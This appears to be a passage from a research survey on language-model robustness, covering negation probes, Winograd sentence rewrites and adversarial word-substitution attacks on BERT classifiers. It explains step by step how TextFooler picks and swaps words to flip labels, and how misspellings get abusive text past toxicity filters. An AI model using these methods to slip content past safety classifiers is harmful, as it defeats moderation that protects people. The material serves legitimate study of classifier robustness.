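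*What BERT Is Not* (Ettinger, 2020) took negation items from psychology experiments. One set comes from a 1983 study of the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a person reads a word. The N400 reflects how well the word fits what came before. After "A robin is not a", it indicated that readers expected "bird" more than "tree", although "bird" makes the sentence false. This early response thus shows much the same insensitivity to negation as BERT, though people can judge the sentence correctly when given time to think.

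The set combines 18 nouns with a correct and an incorrect category, in affirmative and negated sentences, for 72 items. Ettinger compared the probabilities that BERT gave to the two categories. Both sizes of BERT preferred the noun's correct category in every sentence, which made the affirmative sentences true and the negated ones false. Each model therefore scored zero on the 18 negated sentences. With so few sentences, its true accuracy on negation could be as high as about 19%, which would still be very low.

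A further 64 items came from a 2008 experiment that contrasted natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", with stilted ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad". BERT-large gave the true word a higher probability than the false one in all the natural negated sentences and in none of the stilted ones. The reported percentages are multiples of 12.5, which implies only eight sentences in each group. Ettinger suspects that the results differ because the natural statements are more common in the training text. The model's top candidates support that explanation, since for quitting smoking they included "easy" and "difficult" both with and without the negation.

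In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) used GPT-3 to expand the 18 sentence pairs to 750 and tested 22 models. They found that BERT and ALBERT were highly sensitive to negation, and suggest that the small set may have skewed the earlier findings. The models still performed 20% to 57% worse on the enlarged sets, which also included sentences with reversed roles. These results weaken the claim that BERT is insensitive to "not", but they don't show that it handles negation well.

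### Does an isolated negated sentence have a right answer?

In *Context Matters*, Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) make a more basic objection. They argue that "Birds cannot fly" is false in a biology lesson but sensible when said by someone looking at ostriches, or as a wrong option in a quiz. People assume a default context without noticing. A model that completes "Birds cannot ___" with "fly" may have failed to assume that context, rather than misunderstood "cannot".

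They solved this by stating the setting. In a typical item, Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw, and the next sentence is "However, she does like to [MASK]". "Draw" is now wrong in any ordinary reading. In the matching positive items, Jessica tries to draw as often as possible, so repeating the verb is fine. The researchers wrote 43 templates by hand for their three experiments, had a native speaker who is also a philosopher of language review them, and used software to insert names and 91 professions. They often chose the verb that the model ranked highest for that person, to make the model as likely as possible to repeat it.

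The best model was a large RoBERTa with extra training on 315,000 Wikipedia sentences. It repeated the verb in about 8% of negated items and 52% of positive ones. The positive sentences shared fewer words with the sentence containing the blank, so word overlap can't explain the difference. Most of the other models also repeated the verb less often after a negation, but DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, did not.

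The 8% error rate somewhat understates the model's errors, because it includes verbs that the model would rarely have predicted anyway. For the verb it was most likely to predict, the rate was nearly 14%, and for a large BERT with the same extra training it was almost 40%. Placing an irrelevant sentence about the weather between the two sentences raised the best model's error rate to 30%. Gubelmann and Handschuh think it is justified to say that this model understands negation. Their results show that it uses negation, but an irrelevant sentence should not affect a model so much if it has understood what Jessica dislikes.

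Their objection is strongest for sentences like "Birds cannot fly" and weaker for "Platonism is not named after Plato", since it is hard to think of a context that would make the second sentence true. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) kept the stated context and tightened the controls. Its paired sentences differ only in whether they contain a negation, and it adds checks such as double negation and replacing "not" with a non-negating adverb. It still found many limits in how these models handle English negation.

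### Generative models also repeat the answer

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of eight generative models much like the one on BERT. The researchers asked questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?", and counted only cases in which the model had answered the ordinary question correctly, which removes the ambiguity in the 42% figure. The models repeated the original answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, with rates of 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Both now have stronger successors or siblings that the study didn't include.

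When the models did change the answer, they nearly always named something of the right kind, such as another city. They repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it, although confidence ought to make the answer easier to avoid. By altering activity inside several of the smaller models, Yoon and colleagues traced this to two processes, one that lowers the model's support for "Madrid" and one that raises its support for a favoured member of the category, such as "Paris". The model still answers "Madrid" if the reduction is too small or if the favoured member is "Madrid" itself. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) similarly found parts of open-weight models that handle negation correctly, but shortcuts in later layers can override their effect.

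Some of these repetitions may occur because people rarely ask questions like what is not the capital of Spain, so a model trained to be helpful might treat the "not" as a mistake. The study's software and human checks covered grammar and meaning, but they could not make the questions natural. Even so, the results show that the problem is not limited to masked language models or to models from 2019.

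Increasing model size alone has not reliably fixed problems with negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less, until developers trained them to follow instructions. In its own tests, accuracy changed dramatically when a prefix expressed the same negation instead of the word "not".

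### What extra training can teach

Kassner and Schütze qualified their own result by showing that BERT could learn negation from labels, although predicting masked words had failed to teach it in a small artificial language. They trained a BERT model from scratch on sentences built from 200 subjects and 20 adjectives, half of them negated. It filled the blanks correctly in about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but in only 20% of new ones. They then fine-tuned BERT to classify sentences as true or false, and it classified every new sentence correctly.

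This matters for text classifiers because people fine-tune most of them before use. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) used rules to add or remove negation in 200 film reviews, on the principle that a sample needs a new label if the edit makes the old one wrong. BERT's accuracy at judging sentiment fell from 92% to 85%, and RoBERTa's from 94% to 84%. These losses are much smaller than the total failure on "A robin is not a".

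Other researchers changed the training of the underlying model. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) penalises BERT for giving a high probability $p$ to a word that would make a negated sentence false. The penalty is

$$L = -\ln(1 - p).$$

BERT-large gave "Plato" a probability of about 0.79 in the negated sentence about Platonism, which would incur a penalty of 1.56, compared with 0.05 for a probability of 0.05. The training presents the positive sentence first to make clear which word is false, and a second objective keeps the model close to the original BERT. *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis* (2022) instead proposes training models to match words to their meanings, which also covers opposites expressed without "no" or "not".

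The penalty's weakness is that it identifies a wrong word without indicating a right one. When Yoon and colleagues applied this kind of training to Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open models, the model changed its answer to almost every negated question, but only 54% of the new answers were of the right kind, down from nearly 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning on suitable alternatives kept the answers in the right category, but the model gave one stock answer per category about 92% of the time. Both methods would look almost completely successful on a test that counted only changed answers. The researchers' own method, which applies a larger correction when the model is more confident, raised the rate of changed answers from 58% to 97% and kept the answers varied and in the right category.

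*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) avoids the need for labels by training a model to predict whether the next sentence will contain a negation. For instance, a sentence with "not" is fairly likely after "The big gate was locked from the outside". Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, extended this to 214 expressions, including words such as "uncomfortable". In their tests on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negation, BERT-large's accuracy rose from 46.8% to at most 50.1%. The share of related question groups that it answered entirely correctly rose from 2.2% to 6.7%.

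On two narrower tests, by contrast, BERT and RoBERTa scored above 99% on several parts after fine-tuning on matching examples, so Tan and Blanco had to train them on other data to get a useful comparison. Fine-tuning can evidently teach these models to solve a particular form of negation problem almost perfectly, but they remain weak on varied passages. Both encoders date from 2018 and 2019, and newer ones may do better.

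### Rewriting Winograd sentences

Misprimes add a word that should make no difference. Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, tested whether ordinary rewording causes similar errors, and gave people the same sentences as the models. A Winograd sentence contains a pronoun that could refer to either of two people or things, such as "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy". Here "he" refers to the son, but replacing "heavy" with "weak" makes it refer to the man.

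A masked language model has no built-in way to choose between the two. The researchers replace the pronoun with masks, one for each token of a candidate, and average the probabilities that the model gives to the candidate's tokens. The candidate with the higher average is the model's answer. Suppose the model is given

"The man couldn't lift his son because [MASK] [MASK] was so heavy"

and assigns 0.40 to "the" at the first mask, then 0.12 to "son" and 0.08 to "man" at the second. "The son" scores 0.26 and "the man" 0.24, so the model is right. Now put everything in the plural, so that the men can't lift their sons. The sons are still the heavy ones. If the model gives 0.40 to "the", 0.09 to "sons" and 0.11 to "men", the scores are 0.245 and 0.255, and the answer flips to an error. (These probabilities are invented.)

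The researchers applied seven such edits to 285 sentences wherever the grammar allowed. They changed tense, number, gender or voice, replaced names or nouns, inserted a relative clause, or added an adverb. People made the changes by hand but used software to pick the new names and synonyms. The paper gives a total of 2,330 sentences, but its counts by type add up to 2,045. The difference is 285, so one set may have been counted twice.

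Some of these edits change several words. Changing the gender in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him" replaces five of the eleven words, while changing only the names replaces two. To check that the edits had preserved the right answers, three linguistics students reviewed the 99 sentences that most crowdworkers had got wrong. They judged ten too ambiguous to solve, and by majority vote solved 67 of the other 89.

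Stability in the table is the percentage of edited sentences for which the answer stayed the same, whether right or wrong. The baseline picks the candidate that occurs more often near the key words in BERT's training text.

| | Accuracy, originals | Mean accuracy, edited | Mean stability | Tense | Number | Gender | Voice | Names or synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 91.2 | 96.1 |
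| BERT | 61.8 | 60.4 | 81.4 | 89.3 | 69.2 | 88.4 | 79.6 | 68.4 |
| RoBERTa | 69.8 | 64.3 | 79.3 | 91.5 | 77.5 | 61.3 | 79.1 | 68.8 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 88.4 | 87.6 | 95.2 | 96.1 | 94.1 | 97.4 | 91.4 | 96.1 |
| Word-association baseline | 54.4 | 54.2 | 96.3 | 100 | 100 | 73.9 | 100 | 100 |

Stability is a better measure than accuracy for comparing the robustness of BERT and people. BERT changed its answer on about 19% of edited sentences, and people on about 6%. BERT's accuracy fell less after editing, by an average of 1.3 points compared with 3.8 for people, but guessing would give 50%, so BERT had little accuracy to lose.

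With only two candidates, every changed answer goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. BERT's figures therefore imply that it went from right to wrong on roughly 10% of the edited sentences and from wrong to right on almost 9%. For people, the shares were about 5% and 1%. Only the newly wrong answers are adversarial examples in the usual sense, so the combined 19% makes BERT look almost twice as vulnerable as it was. The human figure compares majority votes of three crowdworkers, which are steadier than one person's answers would be.

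High stability does not prove understanding. The word-association baseline was the most stable of all because most edits did not change its choice, but its accuracy was barely above chance. BERT could also keep the same choice when the correct answer changed. In one pair of sentences, Alice looks for her friend Jade in a crowd, and "she" either has good luck or wears a red turban. BERT strongly favoured Alice both times, although Jade is the one wearing the turban. When Abdou and colleagues masked the words that decide between the candidates, BERT often still had a preference, and it tended to choose the candidate that came second.

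Fine-tuning removed most of the instability. RoBERTa improved greatly after training on 2,558 similar puzzles, and the version in the table, trained on about 40,000, was as stable as people, though still less accurate. It did worst on passive sentences and inserted relative clauses. Abdou and colleagues suggest this is because only about 5% of its training puzzles are passive and 6.5% contain a relative clause. But people were also least stable on those two edits, with almost the same scores as the model, so the sentences may be harder to read.

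## Enforcing the limits on word substitution

Abdou and colleagues edited Winograd sentences by hand and had people check that the right answers still held. Most attacks on text classifiers instead use software to swap words and similarity scores to check that the meaning has survived. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, one of the most widely tested of these attacks. On Yelp reviews, it flipped more than 90% of the labels that BERT had got right. That falls to about 5% when the limits on word swaps are strict enough for people to agree, on average, that the edits keep the meaning. Much of the evidence that BERT is brittle therefore depends on where researchers set the limits.

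### How TextFooler chooses its edits

TextFooler needs only the classifier's labels and confidence scores, not its weights. It starts by ranking the words in a text by their saliency. For a text $X$ with the right label $Y$, the program deletes one word $w$ at a time and measures how far the score for $Y$, written $F_Y$, falls:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}).$$

If deleting the word flips the label, the program also adds the rise in the new label's score to the word's importance. Suppose a classifier rates a review 90% negative and 10% positive. A word whose deletion lowers "negative" to 70% gets an importance of 0.20. If deleting another word lowers "negative" to 40% and raises "positive" to 60%, that word gets 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 and goes to the front of the queue. The program then removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the queue, since replacing them tends to ruin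 the grammar.

For each remaining word, in order of importance, TextFooler does the following:

1. It lists up to 50 words with the closest embeddings. These embeddings have had extra processing to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards those that lower the Universal Sentence Encoder's similarity score too far.
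4. If any candidate flips the label, it picks the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most reduces the score of the right label and moves on to the next word.

One of the film reviews that Jin and colleagues attacked describes characters in "impossibly contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The three swaps flipped the label, though the review is just as hostile as before. (The classifier was an older recurrent network, not BERT.)

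The attack lowered BERT's accuracy on single-sentence Rotten Tomatoes reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% and replaced 16.7% of the words. On IMDb film reviews, which average 215 words, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with only 6.1% of the words replaced. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still scored 68.3% on Rotten Tomatoes, so most of the damage comes from finding the right words to change. The search took 166 queries for a typical one-sentence review and 1,134 for an IMDb review.

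Jin and colleagues also had people evaluate the results. The film reviews in that check came from the attack on the recurrent network, and the only BERT examples were 100 sentence pairs, for which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. People gave the original and edited versions the same label for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs. The researchers acknowledged several kinds of failure. One edit changed "One man shows the ransom money" to "One man testify the ransom money". Another changed "a kid is running" to "a girl is running", which changes the right answer if the other sentence mentions only a kid.

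### Checking the edits against four constraints

Morris and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT on IMDb, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes, then tested its edits against their four kinds of constraint. To check whether the edits preserved meaning, they took 100 successful edits from each dataset and paid online workers for ten answers on each.

| Constraint | Test of TextFooler's edits | Result |
|---|---|---|
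| Meaning | People rated from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning | Average of 3.28; the researchers required 4, or "agree" |
| Grammar | LanguageTool, a grammar checker, counted errors before and after | More errors after the edit in 50% of texts |
| Overlap in characters (broken by "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?") | None, because software can measure this directly | – |
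| Non-suspicion | People guessed whether Rotten Tomatoes sentences were real or computer-altered | 69.2% correct, where guessing would give 50% |

The average of 3.28 is close to "not sure", and some individual edits were much worse. TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label went from positive to negative. Many readers would also have judged the edited phrase negative. This counts as a successful attack, although the edit probably changed the correct label and BERT classified the new phrase correctly.

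Jin and colleagues had reported a similarity score of 0.91 out of 1 for their edited film reviews. The different classifiers and the different questions may each explain part of the gap. Jin and colleagues asked whether two texts were similar, and Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. Asking directly whether the changes preserved the meaning avoids this problem, but on average only about five of the ten workers chose the same point on the scale.

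People flagged 57% of the altered sentences as suspicious, but they also flagged 19% of the real ones. Over 40% of the judgments on altered sentences accepted them as real, so the result is less damning than it looks.

### A stricter version of the attack

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which searches in the same way as TextFooler but under tighter limits. They asked workers to rate whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and used the ratings to set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the words' embeddings. They say that TextFooler's minimum was 0.5, although Jin and colleagues give it as 0.7.

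With the word limit in place, Morris and colleagues tried five minimums for the similarity between the whole original and edited texts, from 0.95 to 0.99. They chose 0.98, where people agreed on average that the edits preserved the meaning. They measured similarity with a BERT encoder trained to score it, so the 0.98 isn't directly comparable with a score from the Universal Sentence Encoder. TFAdjusted also rejects any edit that adds an error LanguageTool can detect.

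The table gives attack success rates against BERT. For each of the last three rows, the researchers removed one limit and kept the other two.

| Version | IMDb | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| TFAdjusted, all three limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Without the text-similarity limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
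| Without the word-similarity limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

People's average ratings for meaning, which had ranged from 3.05 to 3.41 across the datasets, rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. Their accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 58.8%.

The word limit accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success. Without it, the attack succeeded on IMDb slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even though the edited text still had to score 0.98 for overall similarity. Swapping one word in a 215-word review hardly changes the embedding of the whole text, which is also why Branch and colleagues' sequence distances were so small. The grammar checker added little, but it might do more alone, because the other two limits had already excluded many of the edits it would have caught.

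TFAdjusted's reported rate of grammatical errors is zero, but the rate counts only new errors that LanguageTool detects, and the same tool had already filtered the texts. Chiang and Lee found that LanguageTool misses most wrongly inflected verbs.

TextFooler's simple search is not the main reason for the low success rate. Under the same limits, Morris and colleagues tested a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of edited texts and combines the most promising ones. On Rotten Tomatoes it succeeded 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's search, but it needed about 4,430 queries per text instead of 27.

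It still isn't an estimate of how many valid edits would fool BERT. The limits reject some valid edits along with the invalid ones, and both searches consider only words close to the original in one set of embeddings, while a person editing by hand has neither restriction.

The paper's ten randomly chosen attempts on Rotten Tomatoes reviews hint at which texts remain vulnerable. TextFooler succeeded on nine, and TFAdjusted succeeded on one by changing a film's "clever bits" to "clever traits". BERT had given that review only a 60.8% probability of being negative, the lowest confidence of the ten, and eight of the others started above 99%. One case proves little, but it fits the idea that strict limits allow only small shifts in the score, which flip a label only when the classifier's confidence was already low.

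### Are the replacements synonyms?

Chiang and Lee examined the words available to an attack before any filtering. They took words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News, a collection of short news items sorted by topic, and listed each word's 30 nearest neighbours in the same kind of embeddings. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the sense the sentence required, according to the dictionary database WordNet. Another 1.01 were synonyms in some other sense, and about 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the same word.

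Taking candidates straight from WordNet doesn't solve the problem, because the database lists synonyms for every sense of a word. "Urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in "the travel agent recommends", but not in "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps made by PWWS, an attack that uses WordNet, and found that 75.4% used a synonym for the wrong sense. Software chose the intended sense of each word, so some swaps are probably misclassified. WordNet is also a strict standard, since a word outside its lists can still fit a particular sentence.

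In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people judge the word substitutions made by four attacks. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE on BERT classifiers for AG News and Yelp. BERT-Attack and BAE use a masked language model's predictions as candidate replacements. For each attack, workers rated 100 word pairs in isolation and 100 swaps shown with a few surrounding words, on a scale from 1 to 7.

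TextFooler scored highest, averaging 3.88 for isolated pairs and 3.47 in context. PWWS scored almost the same for isolated pairs but fell to 2.70 in context, perhaps because it often picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. BAE scored below 2 on both, although it required the highest sentence similarity of the four attacks. The masked language model that supplied its replacements was trained only to find words that fit the sentence, and the replacements often differ in meaning from the original words.

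The ratings also depended on the instructions. In a first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues then added an explanation and rejected workers who failed test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch".

An attack usually changes several words, so the researchers estimated how often every swap in a text would be acceptable. If $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words and $q$ is the share of individual swaps that people accept, the share of valid attacks is roughly

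$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i.$$

In context, 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5, which corresponds to "somewhat agree". At that rate, a text's chance of being valid is 24% with one swap, 5.8% with two and 1.4% with three. Using 5 as the threshold, Hauser and colleagues estimated that the share of successful attacks that were valid was about 4% for TextFooler, slightly lower for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

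The calculation treats the swaps in a text as independent, which they are not. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimates too generous, partly because readers become less forgiving as the changes add up. But their standard is very demanding, because one replacement that people dislike makes the whole text invalid, even if every reader would still call the review negative.

### A similarity check that allowed the text to drift

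Hauser and colleagues also found a flaw in TextFooler's sentence check. After each swap, the program compares the new text with the previous version, not with the original, so every swap can pass while the text moves steadily away from the original. Jin and colleagues write that the check compares against the original, but their printed algorithm uses the previous version.

Correcting this one comparison, without raising any threshold, reduced TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. The error helps explain why the sentence check had been stopping few attacks. When Jin and colleagues removed the check entirely, BERT's accuracy under attack on Rotten Tomatoes fell only from 11.5% to 6.2%.

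Hauser and colleagues thought that Morris and colleagues' thresholds were too strict, because people accepted some swaps with lower similarity scores. The corrected attack succeeded on 42.6% of Yelp reviews when the minimum similarity scores were 0.7 for words and 0.85 for sentences, but on only 11.1% when they were 0.8 and 0.90. Any single figure for BERT's robustness to synonym swaps therefore depends on which near-synonyms are allowed.

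Rare words may explain many of the flips. The words that TextFooler removed from AG News texts occurred a median of 736 times in the training data, and their replacements occurred a median of 18 times. The original words were usually most common in texts with the right label, while about three-quarters of the replacements were most common in texts with some other label. A classifier that only counted words would probably make many of the same mistakes.

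### Defending a classifier with random swaps

If the attacks work by feeding BERT unfamiliar words, training on such words should help. When Jin and colleagues added successful attacks to BERT's training data, the new model's accuracy under attack on Rotten Tomatoes was 18.7%, up from 11.5%. Morris and colleagues trained five models on each version of the data and found no significant change in robustness. They suggest the earlier gain may have come from comparing single training runs, since results varied considerably between runs.

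Hauser and colleagues' defence uses random replacements, which take much less computation to produce than real attacks. During training, the program picks up to 40% of the words in each text, favouring those that most affect the output. It replaces them with words that have similar embeddings and trains the classifier on both the original and the altered text. To classify a new text, the program makes eight copies with different random replacements, adds up the scores for each label and outputs the label with the highest total.

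The extra training lowered TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. Voting over eight copies reduced these figures to 3.9% and 4.4%, and accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than one percentage point.

The last two figures overstate the protection because TextFooler attacked the classifier without the voting step, and the researchers then checked whether voting restored the right label. An attacker who could query the complete system would choose words that still produced the wrong label after voting. Hauser and colleagues expect this to be hard, because random replacements make it difficult to tell which words matter, but they didn't test it. The defence also trains BERT on texts with up to 40% of their words replaced, which the researchers admit may no longer be valid texts. They justify this by the freedom that the attacks have in replacing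 words.

### Do people still give the right label?

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger survey, in which 378 people saw texts produced by nine attacks on DistilBERT classifiers of film and business reviews. In the main part, each person saw five altered texts and five originals, one at a time, and chose a sentiment for each. Asking for a label, which tests whether the classifier made an error, is less strict than asking whether the meaning changed.

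The table compares their results with Hauser and colleagues' for the four attacks that both groups studied.

| Attack | Swaps rated above 5 of 7, in context (Hauser and colleagues) | Estimated valid attacks (Hauser and colleagues) | Texts given the right label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Texts suspected of alteration (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | about 4% | 85.9% | 61.5% |
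| PWWS | 13% | just under 4% | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | under 2% | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | about 1% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Original texts | – | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |

People labelled TextFooler's edited reviews correctly almost as often as unedited ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the label changes it caused in this survey were therefore real classifier errors, even if very few of the edits would count as faithful paraphrases. But people labelled BAE's texts correctly only slightly more often than chance. In many of these texts the sentiment had changed or become unclear, so a high success rate for BAE is weak evidence that a classifier is brittle.

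Across all nine attacks, people gave 28.1% of the altered texts and 11.2% of the originals a label other than the official one, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether people chose the official label, although texts with more changes seemed less clear and more suspicious to them.

Participants suspected 60.3% of the altered texts overall. Ordinary readers would probably suspect fewer, since the participants knew a program had replaced words in some of the texts and were looking for signs of it.

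Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people in their survey were more suspicious of texts without grammatical errors than of texts with them. This strange result may come from a mistake in coding the answers. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis treated "yes" as reporting an error, people were actually more suspicious of ungrammatical texts. The same mistake would explain why people appeared to find fewer errors as the number of changed words rose, while LanguageTool found more.

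### Validity checks in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks have similar problems. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that removes words or replaces them with a masked language model's predictions. People checked a sample of the edited texts and found that only 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Almost all of the sample came from attacks on a RoBERTa model that had already been trained to resist such edits, which may have forced the attack to make more drastic changes. The sample also came from a fact-checking task, where meaning is harder to preserve because changing one name or number can make a true claim false.

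The limits on word substitution can be looser for a topic classifier. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), an attack on a BERT news classifier replaced "Congress" with "Senate" and "final" with "ultimate". Replacing "Congress" may make the story inaccurate, but the story is still about politics. The study's attacks often replaced proper nouns and abbreviations, and the researchers acknowledge that relying only on embedding similarity may be a flaw.

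TextFooler's results show that people can recover the right sentiment from a text that they wouldn't accept as a paraphrase. Some researchers still treat an unchanged label as evidence of unchanged meaning. *LBA* (2026), which presents an attack designed to use few queries, reports that ten volunteers labelled the sentiment of 50 edited reviews from each of two datasets, and were right more often for LBA's texts than for those of four rival attacks. The researchers conclude that LBA preserves the original meaning, but the volunteers judged only sentiment.

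### Does an attacker need to meet every constraint?

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues that much of this effort is misplaced when the concern is security. Someone trying to get an abusive message past a filter needs the filter to accept it and the reader to understand it, but the message doesn't have to be grammatical or look unaltered. Morris and colleagues make a similar exception for illegally shared documents, whose readers know the file is altered and don't mind.

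Chen and colleagues therefore put fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries ahead of small edits and good grammar. They object that most attacks rely on confidence scores, which real filters seldom reveal. To imitate ordinary attackers, they wrote a program that makes simple spelling changes and adds irrelevant words, then tested it on BERT with access only to the predicted label. It succeeded on 72.4% and 64.2% of texts in two collections of toxic comments, compared with 10.4% and 12.5% for TextFooler under the same conditions. On other tasks, the program succeeded on 97.2% of texts in a dataset of computer-generated fake reviews, 38.7% in a dataset of beauty-product reviews, and more than 80% in both datasets for detecting sensitive information in emails. Its success rate was below 8% on all four datasets of spam and unreliable news.

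Dyrmishi and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a fake news story or phishing email must also look as if a person wrote it, or its target won't believe it. Chen and colleagues accept that fluent text works better in such cases, and Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the situation, so they disagree mostly about which situations are typical. Readers who want the message will put up with odd spelling that the target of a deception might not accept.

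Both groups would keep the requirement that edits preserve the relevant meaning, and many word-swap attacks fail it. Chen and colleagues had people score edited texts from 0 to 2 for whether the harmful meaning survived. On toxic comments, their own program scored 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. BERT-Attack had flipped BERT's label on 56.8% of the texts in one of the two collections, but many of its edits probably got past the filter by removing the abuse.

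## Crowdworkers against a film-review classifier

Under strict limits on word swaps, TextFooler failed to change most labels, but this may be because the software chose synonyms poorly, not because there were too few valid edits. A fluent English speaker can pick a word that fits the sentence, so for *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues paid crowdworkers to attack a film-review classifier by replacing single words.

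The workers changed the classifier's label on 48.8% of the reviews, and other readers judged that 58% of those edits kept the review's sentiment. TextFooler scored far higher on both measures. The workers needed only about 11 tries per review, but that count excludes most of the computation that helped them.

### What the crowdworkers did

The classifier, a RoBERTa model with 125 million weights fine-tuned on IMDb reviews, had an accuracy of 93.8%. Mozes and colleagues recruited 43 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. All had completed more than 1,000 jobs, with an approval rate above 98%.

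Each worker did four tasks, with four texts in each. In the first, they wrote film reviews with a given sentiment, and the classifier output the intended label for 90% of them. In the second, they wrote new reviews meant to fool the classifier, 80% of which succeeded. The third task introduced the word-level attack, in which workers could replace individual words in existing reviews but not add or delete any. They didn't have to preserve the meaning or grammar, and they changed the label 86% of the time.

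The fourth task was the same, except that the workers had to preserve both meaning and grammar. Success fell from 86% to 48.8% (83 of 170 reviews). The first three tasks were training, and the fourth always came last and used different reviews, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. Practice should have helped the workers, though, so the new instructions probably caused much of the drop. Mozes and colleagues also gave the task to academic researchers with experience in language processing, who succeeded even less often than the crowdworkers.

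After each submission, the worker saw the classifier's label and its confidence. The interface required at least 15 submissions per review. It also coloured each word by its saliency, here the change in confidence when the software replaced that word with one outside the model's vocabulary. Workers could switch the colours off and undo earlier changes. In the published screenshot, the classifier's initial confidence in its label was 99.76%, which gives an idea of the difficulty.

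Workers spent an average of 111 minutes on the four reviews in the last task, or about 28 minutes per review. The standard deviation was 120 minutes, so a few workers probably took very long or left the page open.

### How many edits kept the sentiment

Mozes and colleagues then recruited 240 other people to rate the results on five-point scales, half of them for sentiment and half for naturalness. Each text received three or four ratings on average. If an attack succeeded, the raters saw the first version that changed the label; if it failed, they saw the version that most lowered the classifier's confidence in the right label. An average sentiment rating below 3 counted as negative and one above 3 as positive. On the unedited reviews, these ratings correlated closely with IMDb's labels (0.89).

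Multiplying the workers' success rate by the share of successful edits that kept the sentiment gives a rough yield of valid examples:

$$0.488 \times 0.58 = 0.28.$$

For 48 of the 170 reviews (about 28%), the classifier's label changed but the readers' verdict did not. In the other successful attacks, the readers' verdict also changed, so the classifier's new label was correct.

Even 28% is probably too high, because Mozes and colleagues excluded 80 texts with an average sentiment rating of exactly 3. They don't report how many of these came from the crowdworkers. If 20 of the 83 successful edits were neutral, the yield would be only 21%. The printed details of one statistical test imply that 675 edited texts from all five attacks (the crowdworkers' and four automatic ones) kept their sentiment, whereas the reported percentages would give about 736 if they applied to every text. Spreading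 the difference evenly gives a better estimate of the crowdworkers' yield, about 26%. Their share of the neutral texts was probably larger than average, because their successful edits moved the sentiment rating by 1.15 points, more than twice as far as those of any automatic attack.

Some failed attacks also exposed classifier errors that the success rate does not count. Readers judged that 10% of the workers' failed edits had changed the sentiment, so the classifier was wrong to keep its original label in these cases.

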